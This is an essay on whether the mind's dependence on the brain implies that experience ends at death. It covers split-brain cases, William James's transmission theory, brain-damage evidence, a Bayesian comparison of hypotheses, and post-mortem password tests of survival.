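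When researchers show a split-brain patient a house on the left, the patient cannot name it but can draw it with the left hand. Roger Sperry flashed a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient drew the dollar sign with his left hand, but said he had drawn a question mark. Each half of the brain also had its own memories. An hour after being shown an object, a patient could still find it with the left hand while denying any knowledge of it.

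The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness. He imagined a simplified experiment in which a patient looks at a screen that is half red and half blue. When asked how many colours there are, the patient writes "Only one" with both hands. When asked which colour it is, the patient writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other.

Others think that the right half works without consciousness. Parfit replied that when injury destroys someone's left hemisphere, the person can still do what the right half of a split brain does, and nobody regards that person as an automaton. The right half typically has the language of a three-year-old, and three-year-olds are conscious. This argument is reasonable, although a right hemisphere on its own may work differently from one that shares a body with the left. The drawing of the house doesn't settle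 the matter either, because it is a report only if a subject deliberately made it, and the two sides disagree about whether the right half is a subject.

The dispute affects how much these patients add to the case for cessation. If Parfit is right, a surgeon can turn one stream of experience into two by cutting some fibres, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a single, indivisible soul has all of a person's experiences. If only the left half is conscious, a believer in souls can say that the soul has only lost a source of information, as it would if the patient went blind in one eye.

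### James's coloured glass

The best-known reply to the dependence argument is older than most of this evidence. In *Human Immortality*, a lecture published in 1898, the psychologist and philosopher William James asked his audience to accept without reservation that "Thought is a function of the brain". But he argued that there are several kinds of function. A kettle produces steam, whereas the trigger of a crossbow only releases the force that moves the bow. Coloured glass transmits light from elsewhere and changes its colour, and the keys of an organ let through air that they don't make.

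The brain might transmit consciousness. James pictured the material world as a veil over a larger reality, with brains as thin places where some light gets through. In this view, when a brain stops, its stream of consciousness disappears from this world, but the source remains intact.

James wanted to show that the mind's dependence on the brain does not logically imply that the mind ends at death. He did not claim to have proved survival. Science, he said, can establish only that consciousness varies with brain activity, and both production and transmission go beyond this. Nobody could explain how a brain would do either, so for the purposes of debate he considered the two theories "exactly on a par". He also thought that transmission made better sense of mediums and apparitions, some of which he believed were real.

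Many critics objected that if a brain lets through part of a larger consciousness, only the larger consciousness will be left when the brain dies. The philosopher Corliss Lamont later illustrated the objection with a red window. If someone smashes the window, there is still light outside, but the red light is gone, as the person would be after the brain dies.

James answered in the preface to the second edition of *Human Immortality* that a reader could suppose there are many individual minds behind the veil instead of one, each keeping all its memories and affections. This makes the theory compatible with personal survival, but it requires the extra claim that when a woman with Alzheimer's disease can no longer remember her children, those memories still exist somewhere she cannot reach.

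### Does damage set the mind free?

In a cruder version of James's idea, the brain is an instrument that an independent mind uses to sense and act. On this view, brain damage is like damage to a television, which spoils the picture but not the broadcast.

Broad thought that the instrument theory did not fit what patients experience. To a man with amnesia, his memories seem to be gone, not just his ability to talk about them. If they return, it seems to him that his mind has changed, not just his power to express it. Broad also imagined a kind, cheerful man who becomes murderous after a head injury. A defender of the instrument theory would have to say that the man is still kind and cheerful but now expresses his kindness by attacking people with carving knives.

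Chris Carter, who defends survival, replies on survivalafterdeath.info that changing a television's components can affect its reception, but this doesn't show that the set makes the programmes. That is true, but the biologist Michael Levin noticed a flaw in the comparison. If removing one transistor made the hero walk on his hands for the rest of the show, we would start to suspect that the set was producing some of the story.

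James's theory can avoid these problems, because a coloured glass affects the light itself. But if the brain limits a larger consciousness, damaging it should presumably remove some of the limits. Gennaro and Fishman argue that brain damage should then improve people's minds, whereas it usually impairs them. The neuroscientist Sam Harris made the same point by saying that a few hammer blows to the head ought to turn anyone into a spiritual genius. Augustine, in *Does Consciousness Depend on the Brain?*, adds that if the brain were only an instrument, a cleverer mind would not need a more complex one, just as a chimpanzee and a person can use the same typewriter.

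One answer is that damage sometimes does enrich experience. Scientific American's *Transcending the Brain* collects examples. Some people have developed artistic skills after a stroke or a bullet wound. Patients reported stronger feelings of self-transcendence after surgeons removed brain tumours, and Vietnam veterans with damage to the frontal and parietal lobes were more likely to have mystical experiences. In one study of a psychedelic drug, the more brain activity fell, the more intense the experience was. *Transcending the Brain* suggests that these cases are rare because damage often destroys the memory or language people need to report such experiences.

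These findings are evidence against the simple rule that less brain activity always means less experience. But that rule was never very plausible, given the powerful slow waves of deep sleep. Some parts of the brain inhibit others, so damaging one part can make another more active. The article argues that a lack of oxygen affects the whole brain and would leave too little energy for this. But nobody knows how much energy a vivid experience needs, and the brain does not fail everywhere at once. The loss of memory or language does not explain the usual pattern either. The woman who cannot see movement reports a loss, even though she can speak and remember perfectly well.

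James had a better answer available, because he thought that the barrier was lowest, and let the most consciousness through, when the brain was most active. Brain damage should therefore reduce how much gets through. Harris's hammer argument refutes a theory in which the brain is the barrier, but not one in which the brain is where consciousness gets through it. F. C. S. Schiller, whose similar theory James quoted, thought that a delicate, complex brain let more consciousness through than a simple one, which also answers Augustine's point about the typewriter.

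The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart offered another answer in 1906. He suggested that we may need a brain to think only while we have a body. The more scratched your glasses are, the worse you see through them, but if you did not need glasses, you would see perfectly after taking them off. In the same way, thought might decline steadily as brain damage increases, yet not end when the brain is destroyed.

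Stephen Braude, a philosopher sympathetic to survival, compares the mind to a laptop that works differently when plugged in but can also run on its battery. Gennaro and Fishman reply that a laptop still needs some source of power, and nobody has found a source for the mind other than the brain. The comparison of the brain to spectacles has the same problem. We know that people can see without glasses because they take them off and tell us, but no one has reported still having experiences after their brain was removed.

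### Putting numbers on the dispute

Suppose that there are five independent findings like those in the first table, each showing that damage takes away part of a person's mind and not just a sense or a movement. We can compare how well three hypotheses predict them:

- **Production:** the brain produces experience, which ends at death. Each finding has a probability of 0.9.
- **Plain transmission:** the mind does its own thinking, remembering and feeling, and uses the brain only to sense and move. Each finding has a probability of 0.3.
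- **Adjusted transmission:** during life, every mental capacity depends on the brain exactly as it would if the brain produced it, but the mind recovers them all at death. Each finding has a probability of 0.9.

These figures are invented, but the result does not depend on their exact values. The probability of all five findings is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, under production and adjusted transmission. Under plain transmission it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, which is 243 times lower. The table shows the effect on two people who start with different opinions:

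| Hypothesis | First person: before → after | Second person: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 33.3% → 49.9% | 50% → 97.7% |
| Plain transmission | 33.3% → 0.2% | 49% → 0.4% |
| Adjusted transmission | 33.3% → 49.9% | 1% → 2.0% |

Both people practically abandon plain transmission. Real findings about the brain are not fully independent, so we could not simply multiply hundreds of them together, but plain transmission would do badly even on a few.

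Adjusted transmission remains as likely relative to production as it was before. The first person still thinks the two equally likely, and the second still thinks production 50 times as likely. No further study of living people could change either ratio, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations of the living. They differ only about what happens after death, and if the dead cannot communicate, adjusted transmission is a form of isolated survival. Schiller considered this an advantage, and boasted that "no evidence in favor of Materialism can possibly affect" his explanation. But for the same reason, observations of the living cannot support his explanation over materialism.

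### Paying for the adjustment

The parapsychologist John Palmer has said he never understood why materialists cite the links between brain and behaviour, since dualists predict them "every bit as much". Augustine replies by asking us to imagine sorting facts, such as that minds mature as brains mature, into two mail bins labelled "individual consciousness requires brain functioning" and "individual consciousness does not require brain functioning". He thinks nearly everyone would put nearly all of them in the first bin.

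Augustine's exercise is less fair than it looks, because its rules don't allow a fact to go in both bins. If Palmer is right that both views predict the facts equally well, the facts belong in both. Augustine's better point is that we should start with the simplest version of each view, before anyone has adjusted it. He uses Elliott Sober's Surprise Principle, which says that an observation strongly favours one hypothesis over another if we would expect it on the first and expect the opposite on the second. If a mind can work after death at least as well as it ever did, it is surprising that a virus can leave it foggy.

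Even this requires an assumption about how well the surviving mind works. The claim that minds can exist without brains does not by itself imply anything about how a virus will affect a mind that has a brain.

Adjusting a hypothesis to fit the facts lowers its prior probability. Suppose that someone who believed in transmission had never heard of brain damage. They might have thought that damage could free the mind, leave it unaffected or impair it exactly as production implies. If they considered these equally likely, the version that fits the evidence would have had only a third of the probability they gave to transmission. They can't give it the other two versions' shares after seeing the evidence.

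The figure of one third is only an example, since nothing makes the three versions equally likely. Someone who found James's picture natural from the start would reduce its probability by less. James described it before most of the modern findings, although he already knew that blows to the head could destroy memory and that different brain areas handled sight, hearing and speech.

Simplicity is another reason to give adjusted transmission a low prior. Broad called the view that the mind depends on the body alone the simplest possible, and said the ordinary facts suggested it but didn't prove it. James denied that production was simpler than transmission, because he thought it was just as mysterious. He was right that nobody could explain how a brain produces experience, and nobody can yet. But we can have good evidence that something happens without knowing how. Augustine points out that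 not knowing how migrating birds navigate is no reason to conclude that the birds don't navigate.

Unlike production, transmission also requires a source of consciousness outside the brain, a place where each person's memories are kept while the person cannot recall them, and some process that reunites the person with those memories at death. We believe that televisions receive a signal because we can visit the studio, or block the signal and watch the picture vanish. Nobody has found such a signal for brains. Gennaro and Fishman add that if a soul acted on the brain, we might expect to find neurons firing without a physical cause. No such firing has been recorded, but this is only modest evidence against a soul acting on the brain, because nobody has traced the cause of every signal in a working human brain.

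These considerations make production more probable than adjusted transmission, but they do not determine how much more probable. People who accept the same neuroscience can reasonably start with different priors, and someone who already has good reason to believe in a God who preserves people may give survival a much higher prior. They then have to argue about those reasons, because more brain scans will not resolve their disagreement.

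### Sudduth and the evidence for survival

Believers can also try to break the tie with direct evidence, such as messages from mediums or children's apparent memories of past lives. In *The Augustine-Braude Bigelow Survival Debate*, the philosopher Michael Sudduth (2024) argues that defenders of survival have rarely shown that their evidence is more likely if people survive death than if a rival explanation is true.

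In an essay about his book on the subject, Sudduth traces their difficulty to the auxiliary assumptions that the survival hypothesis needs. Different assumptions give different survival hypotheses, and he knows of no way to test which is right. Suppose a medium tells a widower the private nickname his wife used for him. If believers may choose whichever assumptions fit the medium's success, their opponents may do the same, for example by assuming that the medium read the widower's mind.

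Broad had already suggested a stranger alternative, that perhaps a person's mind results from combining a brain with a "psychic factor", which can last for a time after death. This factor might carry traces of a mind without being a mind or a person itself. A medium could draw on these traces and produce accurate messages even though the person had not survived.

Sudduth is open to the paranormal. He began his research after he and his wife experienced disturbances they could not explain in an old Connecticut house, and he later studied one medium for three years. He once believed in personal survival and hoped to make the arguments for it work, but he ended up agnostic. He insists that a failed argument for survival gives no reason to think survival is false, though people who believed in it only because of that argument should now doubt it. He does not doubt that consciousness continues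 in some form after death, but thinks that form may not be personal.

His criticism also limits the dependence argument. The mental effects of brain damage are strong evidence against any survival hypothesis that describes the mind in enough detail to make those effects surprising, but much weaker evidence against one that leaves open what survives and how.

Others think the direct evidence is better than this. In 2021 the Bigelow Institute offered prizes of up to $500,000 for essays on the best evidence for survival. Augustine severely criticised the winners, and Braude, Barušs and colleagues (2022) replied in *Not So Fast* that some of the evidence seemed much stronger than sceptics assumed. But three of them, Arnaud Delorme, Dean Radin and Helané Wahbeh, had graded nine kinds of evidence in their own winning essay, and their highest grade was a B+, for mediumship. They graded it no higher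 partly because psychic abilities in the living might explain it.

### Passwords from the dead

A secret password avoids many of the problems with ordinary messages. In the best version, a woman encrypts a message with a key that she tells no one and never writes down. After she dies, mediums try to get the key from her. Anyone can check their answers, because only the right key turns the message into sensible text. No living person knows the key, so a medium could not have learned it from gossip, the family's reactions or someone's mind. Other people have left combination locks that open with a combination based on a secret word.

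Augustine lists 17 people, most of them survival researchers, who died after setting up a test of this general kind:

- Frederic Myers, who died in 1901, left a sealed note. A medium's version of it bore "no resemblance" to the original.
- Richard Hodgson, who died in 1905, invented the word "stabdelta". Every attempt to get it failed.
- Harry Houdini's code was "Rosabelle believe", but this test was worthless because his wife and the medium already knew it.
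- Charles Fryer recorded a poem on tape. Eight people tried to perceive it psychically in 1996, while he was alive, and 35 more tried after he died in 2005. None came close.

The attempts during Fryer's lifetime were a sensible control. If psychics could have read the tape while he was alive, a success after his death would not have shown that he was the source.

According to Augustine, the only people to solve such tests have been fraudulent mediums and professional codebreakers. He also mentions much larger numbers of messages, including those from about 1,000 people who registered with one project. But we cannot count these as 1,000 failures, since many of the people may still be alive and nobody may have tried to obtain the keys from those who have died.

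If we leave out Houdini, 16 of the people on Augustine's list gave no convincing sign. Suppose each had an independent 20% chance of getting the answer through. The chance that all 16 would fail is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so the results are strong evidence against communication that easy. If each had only a 5% chance, all 16 would fail about 44% of the time, so the results are much weaker evidence against communication that difficult.

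The researcher Julie Beischel suggests that the dead may fail to pass on a lock combination because they forget it or lose interest in it, or because the medium filters out information that means nothing to her. Augustine thinks it simpler to suppose that the dead no longer exist. Living people often forget lock combinations, so the dead plausibly might too, but forgetting is less plausible for researchers who devoted much of their lives to the question and knew how much one word would matter. Each explanation also weakens the case for mediums, who supposedly pass on nicknames and childhood stories without difficulty.

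A success would be strong evidence, but not as strong as the odds against guessing suggest. Suppose a medium has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a key, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an undetected leak or fraud. The likelihood ratio for communication with the dead is then at most about 1,000, because a leak or fraud is much more likely than a lucky guess. Several successes in separate, well-guarded tests would soon raise the combined ratio far above that limit.

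Even then, the right key would show only that information had outlasted the brain. Broad's psychic factor might preserve a word as a tape preserves a poem, without anyone experiencing anything. A long conversation would be better evidence of experience, especially if the dead person understood new questions, made jokes and changed their mind. We would then have much the same reasons to attribute experience to them as to a friend on the telephone.

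### Knowing that experience ends

The fourth step of the dependence argument is that experience ends for good, and the evidence about living brains does not quite establish this even if the brain produces experience. Swinburne, a dualist and a Christian, compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. The soul has no experiences without a working brain, but God could restore them by repairing the brain or supplying a new one. Someone who accepts everything neurologists have found can therefore still hope for resurrection. To conclude that experience ends for good, we also need to believe that nothing will ever restore the person. People ordinarily believe this because nobody has seen it happen and we know of no natural process that would do it. Swinburne's hope depends on his reasons for believing in God.

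Isolated survival contradicts cessation, so anyone who knows that experience ends for good can infer that isolated survival is false. It would be odd to say, "I know that my grandmother's experience has ended, but for all I know it continues where no one can detect it." But if knowledge requires evidence that would have been different if a rival hypothesis were true, nobody knows that cessation is true, because isolated survival predicts the same observations.

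However, that standard is very demanding. No observation could refute the idea that other people are unfeeling puppets either, yet we normally say we know when a friend is in pain. If we can reject that idea because the puppets would need so much hidden machinery, the lack of a decisive test does not by itself prevent us from knowing that experience ends at death.

But the case against isolated survival is weaker than the case against the puppets, because we understand much less about why brains and experience go together than about why a burnt hand hurts other people as it hurts us. Some versions of isolated survival are also easier to reject than others. If a dead woman keeps her memories, character and affections, something other than her brain must sustain everything that dementia can take away. A version in which only some bare awareness continues, without memories or thoughts, does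 not require this, so the evidence from particular mental losses counts less against it, although we have no positive reason to believe it either.

A person can therefore be justified in believing that the grandmother they knew no longer experiences anything, and by ordinary standards may know it if it is true. They should be less confident that no experience of any kind remains. Neither belief can be proved, but anyone who demanded such proof would also have to stop claiming to know that other people are conscious.
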